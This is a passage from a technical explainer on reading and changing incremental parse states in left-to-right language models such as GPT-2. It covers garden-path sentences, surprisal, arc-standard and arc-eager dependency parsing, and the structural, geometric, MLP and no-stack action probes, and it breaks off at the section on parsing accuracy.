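# Reading and changing incremental parse states in left-to-right language models

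## Garden-path sentences and left-to-right language models

"When the band left the party went on" is a garden-path sentence, meaning that its beginning suggests one structure but its later words require another. The first six words allow two readings. In one, "the party" is the object of "left" and the main clause has yet to start, as in "When the band left the party the fans went home". In the other, "left" has no object and "the party" is the subject of the main clause. Readers tend to prefer the first reading until they reach "went", which needs "the party" as its subject. "Went" is the disambiguating word, the first word that rules out the initially preferred structure.

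A parser assigns grammatical structure to a sentence. An incremental parser does this word by word, and the partial structure it has built at any point is its parse state. Language models have no built-in parser; they learn to predict the next word from the words before it. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) tried to read a parse state from the internal vectors of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and to change that state to see whether the model's predictions changed accordingly. Later researchers have tried other methods and much larger models. They mainly use garden-path sentences, because the preferred parse and the correct one diverge at a known word. The central question is whether a model holds one parse or several before that word, and what happens to the rejected parse afterwards.

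### Three ambiguities and a measure

The band sentence has an NP/Z ambiguity, in which the verb may take a noun phrase (NP) as its object or have no object (Z, for zero). In an NP/S ambiguity, the verb may take either a noun phrase object or a clause (S, for sentence). *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) gives the example "The guitarist knew the song was too long", where "the song" looks like the object of "knew" until "was" shows that it is the subject of a clause.

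In the MV/RR ambiguity, a verb can be read as either the main verb or the start of a reduced relative clause, which is a relative clause without its "who was" or "that was". *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet". Until "tripped", the woman seems to have brought the sandwich, but the full sentence means that somebody brought it to her.

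Some garden-path sentences are harder than others. In *Against Repair-Based Reanalysis in Sentence Comprehension*, Grodner, Gibson and colleagues (2003) compared an MV/RR sentence, "The boat floated down the river sank", with an NP/S sentence and judged the NP/S sentence substantially easier to understand.

The usual measure of difficulty is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context:

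$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Surprisal computed with a base-2 logarithm is measured in bits. A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and each additional bit halves the probability. The garden-path effect is the extra surprisal at the disambiguating word compared with a control sentence that lacks the ambiguity. For the band sentence, it is the surprisal of "went" minus its surprisal in the control, "When the band left, the party went on". The corresponding effect in people is slower reading at that word.

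*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) proposed surprisal as a measure of human processing difficulty and showed how garden-path sentences produce high surprisal. Hale used a grammar whose rules have probabilities and a parser that keeps every analysis compatible with the words so far. The summed probability of those analyses is the prefix probability. A word's surprisal is the logarithm of the prefix probability before the word divided by the prefix probability after it. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", the word "fell" eliminates every analysis in which "raced" is the main verb, so the prefix probability drops to less than a tenth of its previous value and surprisal rises sharply.

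### Why a hidden state never changes

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector for each token at each layer. That vector is the token's hidden state. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update from one layer to the next as

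$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of attention, and $f_i^l$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. At layer 0, the hidden state is a stored vector for the token. The model turns the most recent token's hidden state at the last layer into probabilities for the next token.

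Attention connects the tokens. Each attention head (a layer has several) computes from every hidden state a query, a key and a value, $q$, $k$ and $v$. The head compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of the tokens up to and including $i$, and returns a weighted average of their values:

$$\sum_{j \le i} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})} \, v_j$$

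where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The condition $j \le i$ makes the model left-to-right, or causal. It also fixes the hidden states for good. The stored vector at layer 0 depends on nothing but its own token. The state at layer 1 depends only on layer-0 states at the same position or earlier, the state at layer 2 only on such layer-1 states, and so on to the top. No later word enters the computation at any point. Software for running these models relies on this fact: as *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) explains, a causal model can compute the keys and values of past tokens once and reuse them at every later step, whereas in a model that attends in both directions each new token would change them all.

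Information therefore flows only forwards, and in a standard transformer it moves between positions only through attention. *Sightline* (2026) bases its analysis of data flow on this fact. (Some hybrid models add other layers that also carry information across positions.) *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head at layer 3 can use only the representations that earlier tokens have at that layer. If the link between "left" and "party" formed at layer 8 of the token "party", the early layers of "went" would have to recompute it or do without it.

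Garden-path sentences are puzzling because the hidden states at "party" are identical at every layer whether the next word is "went" or "the", yet the correct parse differs. Eisape and colleagues noticed this difficulty when they recovered the right structure from GPT-2 for both kinds of sentence. Since the earlier states are fixed, any change in the parse has to come from later tokens, which can combine those states in new ways. The architecture doesn't determine whether the states at "party" contain the material for both parses or only for the preferred one, which later tokens then override.

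One response is to update the keys of earlier tokens as new ones arrive, as *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The paper uses the garden-path sentence "the old man the boat" to illustrate how fixed keys may limit a model. Its models predict text better than standard ones on general benchmarks. This suggests that updating keys is useful, but it doesn't show that fixed keys cause standard models to fail on garden-path sentences.

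Researchers use probes and interventions to find out what the fixed states contain. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech or a parser's next step, from the hidden states of a model whose weights stay frozen. If it succeeds on new sentences, the hidden states carry information about that property. In an intervention, researchers change hidden states while the model runs to see how the output changes. If a shift towards one parse makes continuations that fit that parse more probable, the predictions depend on whatever the researcher shifted.

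A successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models. Of 147 studies with probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. This rate hardly varied between phenomena, although the models' behaviour is clearly better on some than on others. The reviewers take this mismatch as evidence that probing alone is a poor guide to what a model uses. Only 19% of the studies used interventions.

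### Serial or parallel, repair or reanalysis

The hypotheses about language models come from an older debate about how people parse sentences. Gibson and Pearlmutter (2000), in *Distinguishing serial and parallel parsing*, define a serial parser as one that maintains at most one structure at a time, and a parallel parser as one that maintains more than one in at least some circumstances. Lyn Frazier is the best-known proponent of serial parsing. On Frazier's account, which Ferreira and Henderson (1991) summarise, the parser commits to one structure on principles of its own, and a garden path results when that commitment is wrong. Paul Gorrell, Edward Gibson and Daniel Jurafsky have defended parallel models, which rank several structures and may drop those ranked too far below the best. Hale's parser is fully parallel. It keeps every structure that still fits the words, and it does not reanalyse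 the sentence after a garden path.

A garden-path effect alone cannot show whether readers parse serially or in parallel. Lewis (2000), in *Falsifying Serial and Parallel Parsing Models*, shows how closely each kind of model can imitate the other. The best evidence against serial parsing at the time came from sentences such as "The report that the dictator bombed the country seemed to be false". Neal Pearlmutter and Aurora Mendelsohn found that readers had more trouble at "bombed" than at "described" in the same position. "Bombed" is plausible on the preferred reading, where the clause gives the content of the report, and odd only on the other reading, where the dictator bombed a report. Readers thus seemed to have computed the dispreferred structure well before anything in the sentence required it.

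But a serial parser that sometimes picks one reading and sometimes the other would produce the same average. Lewis concluded that two kinds of model were still viable, ranked parallel models and probabilistic serial ones, each with some means of reanalysis. He also allowed for a parser that leaves the structure partly unspecified, which would be neither serial nor parallel. He suggested stacking ambiguities as a harder test. "Mary suspected the students who saw her" has eight possible structures, all easy to recover, and a parallel parser would have to carry all eight forward.

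This difficulty is smaller with a language model because the same prefix always yields the same hidden states, so a researcher can look for traces of both parses within a single run. Averaging over many sentences is less reliable, since a model might commit to one parse on one sentence and the other on the next.

Researchers also disagree about how a parser recovers from a wrong parse. A parser that uses repair keeps its first structure and alters it. In "The Australian woman saw the famous doctor had been drinking quite a lot", it would detach "the famous doctor" from "saw", insert a clause between them, and leave the rest unchanged. Richard Lewis, Janet Fodor and Atsu Inoue, and Patrick Sturt, Martin Pickering and Matthew Crocker have all proposed versions of repair. Grodner and colleagues argue that the parser instead reprocesses the words with its ordinary operations, or promotes an alternative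 it has kept. They object that repair needs extra machinery to decide which links to break and where to reattach the pieces. They also object that the first structure offers little to repair in a sentence like "The warehouse fires many employees each spring", where the parser must change "fires" from a noun to a verb. They add that either method of recovery is compatible with either a serial or a parallel parser.

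Grodner and colleagues use "reanalysis" both for repairing a parse and for starting again from the words. Hanna and Mueller, who study these questions in language models, use it only for starting again, in contrast to repair. The narrower sense suits a transformer because it cannot rewrite old hidden states. Repair in a transformer can only mean that later tokens rely on the parse-specific information already in those states. Reanalysis means that later tokens bypass that information and use parse-neutral information, such as the identity of the words. In people, either kind of recovery is often incomplete. Christianson et al. (2001) found that readers frequently finish a garden-path sentence still holding part of their first misreading.

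### The behavioural evidence

Futrell and colleagues tested whether language models behave as though they track a parse state, and measured only surprisal. They studied three LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that carry a running state forward and overwrite it at each word, and one recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which builds phrase-structure trees as part of computing each word's probability. None of the four models was a transformer. The RNNG was trained on about a million words of parsed text from the Penn Treebank. One LSTM was trained on the same text without the trees, so comparing the two separates the effect of the trees from that of the data.

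For the NP/Z ambiguity, they wrote 32 sets of sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". Within each set, they varied whether a comma followed the first verb and whether that verb could take an object. The comma ends the clause, so it should remove the garden path. Replacing "scratched" with "struggled", which cannot take an object, should also remove it, provided the model infers from the verb that the clause has ended and retains that information over the six words before "took off". For the MV/RR ambiguity, they compared "brought" with "who was brought" in 29 sets.

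| Model | Training text | Tokens | Lower surprisal with comma (NP/Z) | Smaller effect after intransitive verb (NP/Z) | Extra surprisal without "who was" (MV/RR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JRNN (LSTM) | One Billion Word Benchmark | about 800 million | yes | yes | 1.9 bits |
| GRNN (LSTM) | Wikipedia | about 90 million | yes | yes | 3.6 bits |
| RNNG | Penn Treebank with trees | about 1 million | yes | not detected | 2.8 bits |
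| TinyLSTM | Penn Treebank, words only | about 1 million | yes, very small | not detected | 0.3 bits |

All four models gave "took off" a higher surprisal when the comma was missing. Only the two LSTMs with large training sets had a reliably smaller garden-path effect after intransitive verbs, and even in those the effect did not disappear. The RNNG's explicit trees did not make up for its small training set here. They seem to have helped a good deal with main-verb/reduced-relative (MV/RR) ambiguities, where the RNNG's effect was about nine times that of the LSTM trained on the same words. Replacing "brought" with "given", which cannot be a main verb, still left a significant garden-path effect in every model but the smallest.

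A second experiment tested how long the effect lasts. In "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon in ancient times grew", seven words separate "wrote" from "grew", compared with two ("the book") in a matched sentence. The longer stretch weakened the garden-path effect in GRNN and TinyLSTM but did not reliably change it in the other two models. In people, by contrast, the effect is larger when the ambiguity lasts longer.

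These results suggest a syntactic state because the critical words are the same across conditions. How surprising "took off" is depends on a comma or a verb several words back, as it would if the model had been treating "the vet" as an object. But surprisal is a property of the output, so it could reflect a parse, a looser set of cues about where clauses end, or a mixture. Surprisal also doesn't show how many parses a model keeps. The RNNG computes its surprisals by summing over a set of candidate parses, while the LSTMs store no explicit parses, yet both produce garden-path effects. Eisape and colleagues later found the transitivity effect in GPT-2 as well, where a transitive verb made the zero-object continuation more surprising, and then examined the hidden states themselves.

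## The parser state that the probes look for

Eisape and colleagues looked in GPT-2's hidden states for the state of a parser that builds dependency trees. A dependency tree links the words of a sentence directly, with no separate units for phrases or clauses. Each link, or arc, runs from a head to a dependent, a word that modifies the head or fills a role such as its subject or object. In "the party", "party" is the head and "the" is its dependent, and in "the band left", "left" is the head and "band" is its dependent. In *Dependency Parsing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a dependency tree as one in which every word has exactly one head and a single path leads to it from ROOT, an artificial item placed above the main verb.

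The two readings of "When the band left the party" share most of their arcs. "Left" is the head of "When" and "band", and each noun is the head of its article. The "when" clause modifies the main clause, so "left" will depend on the main verb in either reading. The readings differ in the head of "party", which is "left" if the band left the party and "went" if the party went on.

### Words without a head

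At "party" the main verb, "went", has not appeared yet, so "left" has no head. In the reading where "left" has no object, "party" has no head yet either, and no arc joins the two words because both will depend on "went". A tree that connected all six words would have to link them anyway. This is one reason Eisape and colleagues moved on from a simpler method, which estimates the distances between words in the tree and then connects all the words by the shortest links.

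The gap is unavoidable, as Nivre (2004) showed in *Incrementality in Deterministic Dependency Parsing*. Three words can form seven trees without crossing arcs, and two of those trees have no arc between the first word and the second. In one of the two, both words depend on the third, as "left" and "party" both depend on "went". No dependency parser can connect such words before their head arrives. Nivre also used Swedish text to test a parser designed to connect words as early as possible. It still had two or more unconnected pieces in 31% of its intermediate states. For sentences where it ended with a complete tree, the figure was 13%.

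The path between two words may run through words still to come, so Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023), in *On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing*, do not require a partial parse to be connected. A parser can instead add placeholders for those words. *Incremental Natural Language Processing* (2018) describes a parser by Noji and Miyao that does this, but it still leaves the beginnings of sentences in separate pieces.

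### The stack and its actions

An arc-standard parser keeps the unconnected pieces on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at the top. Each item is a subtree represented by its root word, so once "party" has taken its article, the item "party" stands for "the party". In Nivre's version, the parser reads an existing sentence. One action shifts the next word onto the stack, and two others each join the top two items.

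A generative parser produces the sentence as well as the tree. As Zhao, Lou and Tu (2024) explain in *Dependency Transformer Grammars*, the arc-standard system needs only one change for this: the action GEN, which generates a word and puts it on the stack, replaces the shift. If $S|i|j$ is a stack with $j$ on top and $i$ just below it, the actions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{GEN}(w):&\quad S \;\Rightarrow\; S|w \\
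\text{LEFT-ARC}:&\quad S|i|j \;\Rightarrow\; S|j, \quad \text{adding } j \rightarrow i \\
\text{RIGHT-ARC}:&\quad S|i|j \;\Rightarrow\; S|i, \quad \text{adding } i \rightarrow j
\end{aligned}
$$

LEFT-ARC makes the top item on the stack the head of the one below it, so the arc points left. RIGHT-ARC makes the lower item the head of the top one. Both actions remove the dependent from the stack, so nothing can attach to it afterwards.

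The parser starts with only ROOT on the stack. In the version that Eisape and colleagues use, it stops when only ROOT remains and it has generated the full stop. Every word enters the stack once and leaves it once, so a sentence of $n$ words takes $2n$ actions. The action sequence fully determines the tree, and they define the parse state at a word as the sequence of actions up to and including the GEN that produced it. A probabilistic parser of this kind assigns a sentence and its tree the joint probability

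$$P(\text{words}, \text{tree}) = \prod_i P(a_i \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th action and each GEN includes the choice of word.

The generative parser has to choose between GEN and an arc before the next word exists, whereas many ordinary parsers look ahead. Ezquerro and colleagues built parsers on language models and other networks that read strictly from left to right. For English, their best parser of the arc-eager type (described below) gave 72.9% of words the right head without looking ahead, and 83.3% when it could see one more word. So the choice a parser makes at "party" is partly a prediction about what comes next.

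### The band sentence, action by action

The full sequence for "When the band left the party went on", leaving out the full stop, is as follows.

| Step | Action | Arc added | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GEN(When) | | ROOT, When |
| 2 | GEN(the) | | ROOT, When, the |
| 3 | GEN(band) | | ROOT, When, the, band |
| 4 | LEFT-ARC | band → the | ROOT, When, band |
| 5 | GEN(left) | | ROOT, When, band, left |
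| 6 | LEFT-ARC | left → band | ROOT, When, left |
| 7 | LEFT-ARC | left → When | ROOT, left |
| 8 | GEN(the) | | ROOT, left, the |
| 9 | GEN(party) | | ROOT, left, the, party |
| 10 | LEFT-ARC | party → the | ROOT, left, party |
| 11 | GEN(went) | | ROOT, left, party, went |
| 12 | LEFT-ARC | went → party | ROOT, left, went |
| 13 | LEFT-ARC | went → left | ROOT, went |
| 14 | GEN(on) | | ROOT, went, on |
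| 15 | RIGHT-ARC | went → on | ROOT, went |
| 16 | RIGHT-ARC | ROOT → went | ROOT |

The readings separate at step 11, where the parser takes RIGHT-ARC instead of GEN for "When the band left the party the fans went home". This adds the arc from "left" to "party" and removes "party", so the stack is [ROOT, left]. After "the fans", the stack is [ROOT, left, fans], and from there the actions follow the table again, with "fans" as the subject of "went".

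If the parser has taken RIGHT-ARC and the next word is "went", "party" is no longer on the stack, so "went" cannot take it as a subject. A parser that gives RIGHT-ARC most of the probability at step 11 therefore gives "went" little probability, which produces a garden-path effect. The parser also cannot undo RIGHT-ARC, because under the standard formal definition, set out in *Algorithms for Deterministic Incremental Dependency Parsing* (Nivre, 2008), an incremental parser never removes an arc it has added.

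Repair would therefore need extra actions that alter existing arcs. A parallel parser can instead keep several action sequences at once. The beam search that Jurafsky and Martin describe does this by extending a fixed number of the best-scoring sequences together. The three actions work with both serial and parallel parsing.

### Why GEN does not mean "no object"

An arc-standard parser builds its trees from the bottom up, so a word must have all its own dependents before it joins its head. Nivre says this is why the system delays some arcs that it could in principle add at once. Step 11 is therefore not a straight choice between RIGHT-ARC for the reading with an object and GEN for the reading without one.

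Suppose the sentence continues "When the band left the party that was raging". The relative clause "that was raging" depends on "party". If the parser had already attached "party" to "left", "party" would no longer be on the stack, and the relative clause would have nothing to attach to. The correct action at step 11 is therefore GEN, even if "party" is the object. Once the parser has built the relative clause and attached it with RIGHT-ARC, the stack is [ROOT, left, party] again, and the parser has the same choice as at step 11.

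| Action at step 11 | Continuation after "When the band left the party" | Role of "party" |
|---|---|---|
| RIGHT-ARC | "the fans went home" | object of "left" |
| GEN | "went on" | subject of "went" |
| GEN | "that was raging the fans went home" | object of "left" |
| GEN | "that was raging went on" | subject of "went" |

Buys and Blunsom (2015) state in *A Bayesian Model for Generative Transition-based Dependency Parsing* that if the parser generates a word (GEN) when it could have joined the top two items on the stack, those items can be the top two again only after the upper one has gained a dependent to its right. At step 11, GEN therefore excludes only an object that gains no more dependents to its right. The next word often decides between the remaining readings. "Went" excludes the object reading, but "that" leaves both open, so Eisape and colleagues used "that was raging" as a continuation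 consistent with both.

In terms of probability, leaving aside LEFT-ARC (which would make "left" a dependent of "party" and fits neither reading):

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{RIGHT-ARC}) &= P(\text{object, complete}) \\
P(\text{GEN}) &= P(\text{no object}) + P(\text{object, more to come})
\end{aligned}
$$

The no-object reading is thus at most as probable as GEN. If a parser gives GEN a probability of 0.4, the no-object reading could have any probability from 0 to 0.4. Likewise, the object reading is at least as probable as RIGHT-ARC.

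The delay is also present in the training data for classifiers that predict these actions, including probes trained on hidden states. Annotated text supplies trees, which researchers convert into actions, usually by the rule that Jurafsky and Martin give. The action is LEFT-ARC if the tree contains that arc. Otherwise, it is RIGHT-ARC if the tree contains that arc and the top word already has all its dependents. In all other cases it is GEN, which moves on to the next word. Every object followed by a relative clause or other modifier is therefore a training example for GEN.

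The rule also selects one sequence where several would give the same tree. As Buys and Blunsom note, a parser may postpone a LEFT-ARC while the top word still lacks some of its right dependents. For example, in the object reading, the parser could attach "party" to "left" first and "band" afterwards. A classifier trained on the rule's output learns only from the sequence with the earliest possible arcs.

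This affects how to interpret the study by Hanna and Mueller, who also trained action probes and took GEN to indicate the reading without an object. (They call the arc from verb to object LEFT-ARC; under the definitions above it is RIGHT-ARC.) They tested the probes on beginnings such as "After the politician rejected the bill", where "rejected" requires an object. The probes usually gave some probability to both actions, and Hanna and Mueller inferred that the probes are less sensitive than the model's own predictions to which readings are possible. But GEN would be correct if "that the senator wrote" came next, so some probability for GEN is reasonable here. The delay does not explain the opposite error, where the arc keeps some probability after a verb like "arrived", which cannot take an object.

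### Attaching the object sooner

Nivre's alternative, the arc-eager parser, adds each arc as soon as both of its words are available. Its arcs link the top of the stack to the next word, which waits in a buffer outside the stack. RIGHT-ARC attaches that word and pushes it onto the stack, where it can still gain dependents. A fourth type of action, REDUCE, later removes it. Jurafsky and Martin compare the two systems on "Book the flight through Houston", which takes ten actions in each. The arc-eager parser links "book" to "flight" with its fourth action, while the arc-standard parser does so with its ninth, after it has attached "Houston" to "flight".

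In a generative arc-eager parser, GEN has to put each new word in the buffer first because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, both words must exist before an arc can join them. The word then moves onto the stack when the parser generates the next one. In the band sentence, once "party" has taken its article, "party" is in the buffer and "left" is on top of the stack. RIGHT-ARC now makes "party" the object of "left", whether or not "that was raging" follows. GEN instead pushes "party" onto the stack without a head, after which only a later word can become its head. The choice between RIGHT-ARC and GEN therefore corresponds to whether "left" has an object.

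With a bare "the party", both parsers make the decision at the same word. With a modifier, the arc-standard parser must delay the decision, and the modifier can be arbitrarily long. Ezquerro and colleagues use this difference to define a parser as strongly incremental with delay $k$ if, after reading $i$ words, it can have built every possible partial parse of the first $i-k$ words. Arc-eager parsers meet this condition, but arc-standard parsers do not.

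An arc-eager state takes more to describe because items on its stack may already have heads, while items on an arc-standard stack never do. The stack can be [ROOT, left, party] after either choice, so the state must also record whether "party" already has a head.

There is little evidence on which system suits a language model better. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with 252 million parameters to generate parser actions along with words, and restricted the models' attention to follow the parser's stack. The arc-standard version predicted text slightly better than the arc-eager one, with a perplexity of 14.9 against 15.5 (lower is better). It also gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 76.1% of test pairs, against 75.2%. But these models learned from parsed text and had a built-in stack, so the comparison is weak evidence about what GPT-2 learns from plain text. Eisape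 and colleagues used only arc-standard actions and acknowledged that another set, such as arc-eager, might represent unfinished sentences better. Hanna and Mueller doubt that a language model encodes the specific mechanism that such probes assume.

### Crossing arcs and arc labels

Neither parser can produce crossing arcs. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "JetBlue canceled our flight this morning which was already late", the relative clause depends on "flight" but "morning" depends on "canceled", so the two arcs cross. Eisape and colleagues left such sentences out of their training and test data. This matters little in English, where such sentences are uncommon, and the garden-path sentences discussed here have no crossing arcs.

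The actions also lack labels such as "subject" and "object". Adding them would require a separate LEFT-ARC and RIGHT-ARC for each relation. With the 37 relations of Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, the parser would have 75 actions instead of three. Without labels, RIGHT-ARC from "left" to a noun shows only that the noun depends on the verb. In "When the band left that night the party went on", the parser takes the same action for "night" as it would for an object, although "night" is when the band left.

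## Three probes that read parser actions from hidden states

Eisape and colleagues began with the structural probe, which looks for a whole dependency tree in the distances between hidden states. The probe, introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019), works on complete sentences. Its problems with unfinished sentences led to the three action probes.

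### Trees as distances

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of arcs on the path between them. In the finished band sentence, "party" is one arc from "went" and two arcs from "left". The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, apart from the direction of its arcs, because two words are joined by an arc exactly when their distance is one.

The structural probe multiplies the difference between two hidden states by a matrix $B$ and takes the squared length of the result:

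$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

The matrix lets the probe ignore whatever else the hidden states contain. Training adjusts only $B$, to bring these squared distances close to the tree distances $d_T$ in annotated sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \, d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \, \right|$$

where $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. An algorithm then finds the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. To find the direction of each arc, researchers train a matrix in the same way to predict a word's depth, its distance from the root. The shallower of two linked words is the head.

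Squared distances suit trees because of Pythagoras's theorem. If each arc is a step of length 1 at right angles to every other arc, the squared distance between two words $k$ arcs apart is $k$. Ordinary distances cannot always match a tree. For example, three dependents of the same head would each have to be 1 from the head and 2 from one another, which is impossible because each would have to lie directly opposite both of the others. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post explaining the method, reports that squared distances also worked considerably better in practice.

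Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT, two language models that use the words on both sides of each word. They found none for simple baselines, such as word vectors that ignore context. Eisape and colleagues later found that GPT-2 does almost as well as two-sided models of similar size. The correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.85 for both GPT-2 XL and the smaller standard version of BERT.

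Unfinished sentences are harder because hidden states don't change as later words arrive, so the distance between "left" and "party" is fixed. It should be 1 if "party" is the object of "left" and 2 if it is the subject of "went", but the probe has to give one value for both. The minimum spanning tree can still be correct. For example, if the squared distance between "left" and "party" is 1.5 and "went" follows at a squared distance of about 1 from both, the tree links them through "went" and drops the direct link. If the sentence instead continues "the fans went home", "went" is further from "party", and the direct link stays. Eisape and colleagues saw GPT-2's trees change in this way at "went".

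But a spanning tree cannot leave "party" without a head before "went" appears, and it gives no probabilities for competing parses. Eisape and colleagues note that one could turn each tree's total distance into a probability, but they predict arc-standard actions instead.

### Three ways to predict an action

Each of the three probes gives probabilities for GEN, LEFT-ARC and RIGHT-ARC, and is based on a different hypothesis about how GPT-2 encodes a partial parse. In the formulas below, $h_j$ is the hidden state of the root word of the top stack item, and $h_i$ is the hidden state of the root word of the item just below it.

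The geometric action probe assumes that the distances and depths of the structural probe are enough to choose an action:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{GEN}) &= \sigma\!\left(\frac{d_B(h_i, h_j) - \tau}{\beta}\right) \\
P(\text{LEFT-ARC}) &= \big(1 - P(\text{GEN})\big)\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\|h_i\|_B - \|h_j\|_B}{\beta}\right) \\
P(\text{RIGHT-ARC}) &= \big(1 - P(\text{GEN})\big)\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\|h_j\|_B - \|h_i\|_B}{\beta}\right)
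\end{aligned}
$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. GEN therefore has a probability of one half when the distance equals the threshold $\tau$, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the probabilities change around that point. The length $\|h\|_B$ of the transformed vector $Bh$ stands for depth. If the two words are far apart, the probe favours GEN. If they are close, it favours an arc that makes the deeper word the dependent. (The printed equations in the paper swap the two arc probabilities, which contradicts the paper's own explanation of depth.)

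The MLP action probe drops the assumption about geometry. It joins the two hidden states end to end and passes them through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network:

$$P(a) \propto \exp\!\big(e_a^\top \, \text{MLP}([h_i, h_j]) + b_a\big)$$

Each action $a$ has its own learned vector $e_a$ and number $b_a$. The network has three layers, and its hidden layers are as wide as GPT-2's hidden states. The hypothesis is that the hidden states of the top two items contain enough information to choose the next action, in whatever form GPT-2 encodes it.

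The no-stack action probe receives the hidden states of all the words so far, and no stack to select among them. A recurrent network with 200 units keeps a running summary $v_k$ of the parser's actions. The probe uses this summary to compute a weighted average $\tilde{h}$ of the hidden states:

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_k &= \text{RNN}(v_{k-1}, a_k) \\
\tilde{h} &= \text{Attention}(h_{<t}, v_k) \\
P(a) &\propto \exp\!\big(e_a^\top \, \text{MLP}([\tilde{h}, v_k]) + b_a\big)
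\end{aligned}
$$

where $h_{<t}$ are the hidden states of the words before word $t$. This design allows for a parse state spread over the whole prefix, from which the probe has to learn what matters at each step.

Eisape and colleagues trained the probes on action sequences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text, to predict each correct action given the correct actions before it. They tested different layers separately. ROOT has no hidden state in GPT-2, so each probe learned its own vector for it. The geometric probe started from a matrix trained as a structural probe.

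They used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-2 XL, with about 1.6 billion. They trained the no-stack probe only on the smaller model because they had limited computing resources.

### From actions to a parse

A probe that predicts single actions does not yet parse a sentence, because one wrong action changes the stack for all the later ones. Eisape and colleagues therefore used word-synchronous beam search, which keeps several partial parses and compares them each time they generate a word. They set both of its beams to ten:

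1. The search starts with a single partial parse that has only ROOT on its stack.
2. GPT-2 computes the hidden states of the words so far.
3. For each partial parse, an inner beam search tries sequences of actions, each ending in GEN, and keeps the ten most probable. It considers only actions that the arc-standard rules allow.
4. The search pools these extensions, up to 100 in all, and keeps the ten partial parses with the highest scores.
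5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each word, and at the end of the sentence it completes the trees.

The score of a parse is the product of its action probabilities. The search compares parses at each word because they may need different numbers of actions to reach the same word. After the parser attaches the article to "party", the reading without an object needs only GEN to reach "went", while the reading with an object needs RIGHT-ARC and then GEN. If the search compared parses after equal numbers of actions, one parse would have generated "went" and the other would not.

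The score leaves out word probabilities. In a generative parser, the parse that makes "party" an object gives "went" a low probability, which lowers its rank. GPT-2 computes the probability of "went" from the preceding words alone, so it is the same for every parse in the search, and only the action probabilities can distinguish the parses.

For the geometric and MLP probes, this has an odd consequence in the band sentence. In the object reading, the stack after "went" is [ROOT, left, went]. In the other reading it is [ROOT, left, party, went], and one LEFT-ARC makes it [ROOT, left, went] too. From there on, both parses have the same stack and the same hidden states, so each later action has the same probability in both. The ratio of their scores is therefore

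$$\frac{\text{no object}}{\text{object}} = \frac{P(\text{GEN} \mid \textit{left}, \textit{party}) \; P(\text{LEFT-ARC} \mid \textit{party}, \textit{went})}{P(\text{RIGHT-ARC} \mid \textit{left}, \textit{party}) \; P(\text{GEN} \mid \text{ROOT}, \textit{left})}$$

Only $P(\text{LEFT-ARC} \mid \textit{party}, \textit{went})$ depends on "went", and it is at most 1, so the disambiguating word can lower the correct parse's probability relative to the wrong one's but never raise it. Suppose the probe gives RIGHT-ARC 0.6 and GEN 0.4 at "party", and then gives GEN 0.95 in the object reading. The object reading leads by 0.57 to 0.40. If the probe then gives 0.9 to the arc that makes "party" the subject of "went", the correct parse falls to 0.36 and the lead grows, even though "went" has no subject in the object reading.

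This is a case of label bias, a weakness of incremental parsers whose scores for past decisions do not depend on later words. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, avoid it by recomputing the scores of all possible arcs after every word. They can do this because they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a bidirectional model, to parse prefixes instead of probing a frozen left-to-right model. The no-stack probe is less restricted than the other two because its summary of past actions can lead to different probabilities for the same stack, but it also cannot revise the scores of earlier actions.

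Severe garden paths are probably rare in newspaper text, so this weakness need not lower the overall parsing results much.

### Parsing accuracy

Eisape and colleagues evaluated the probes with two metrics. Action perplexity measures how well a probe predicts each correct action. A perfect probe has a perplexity of 1, and one that gives all three actions equal probability has a perplexity of 3. The unlabeled attachment score is the percentage of words that receive the right head in the parse from the beam search.

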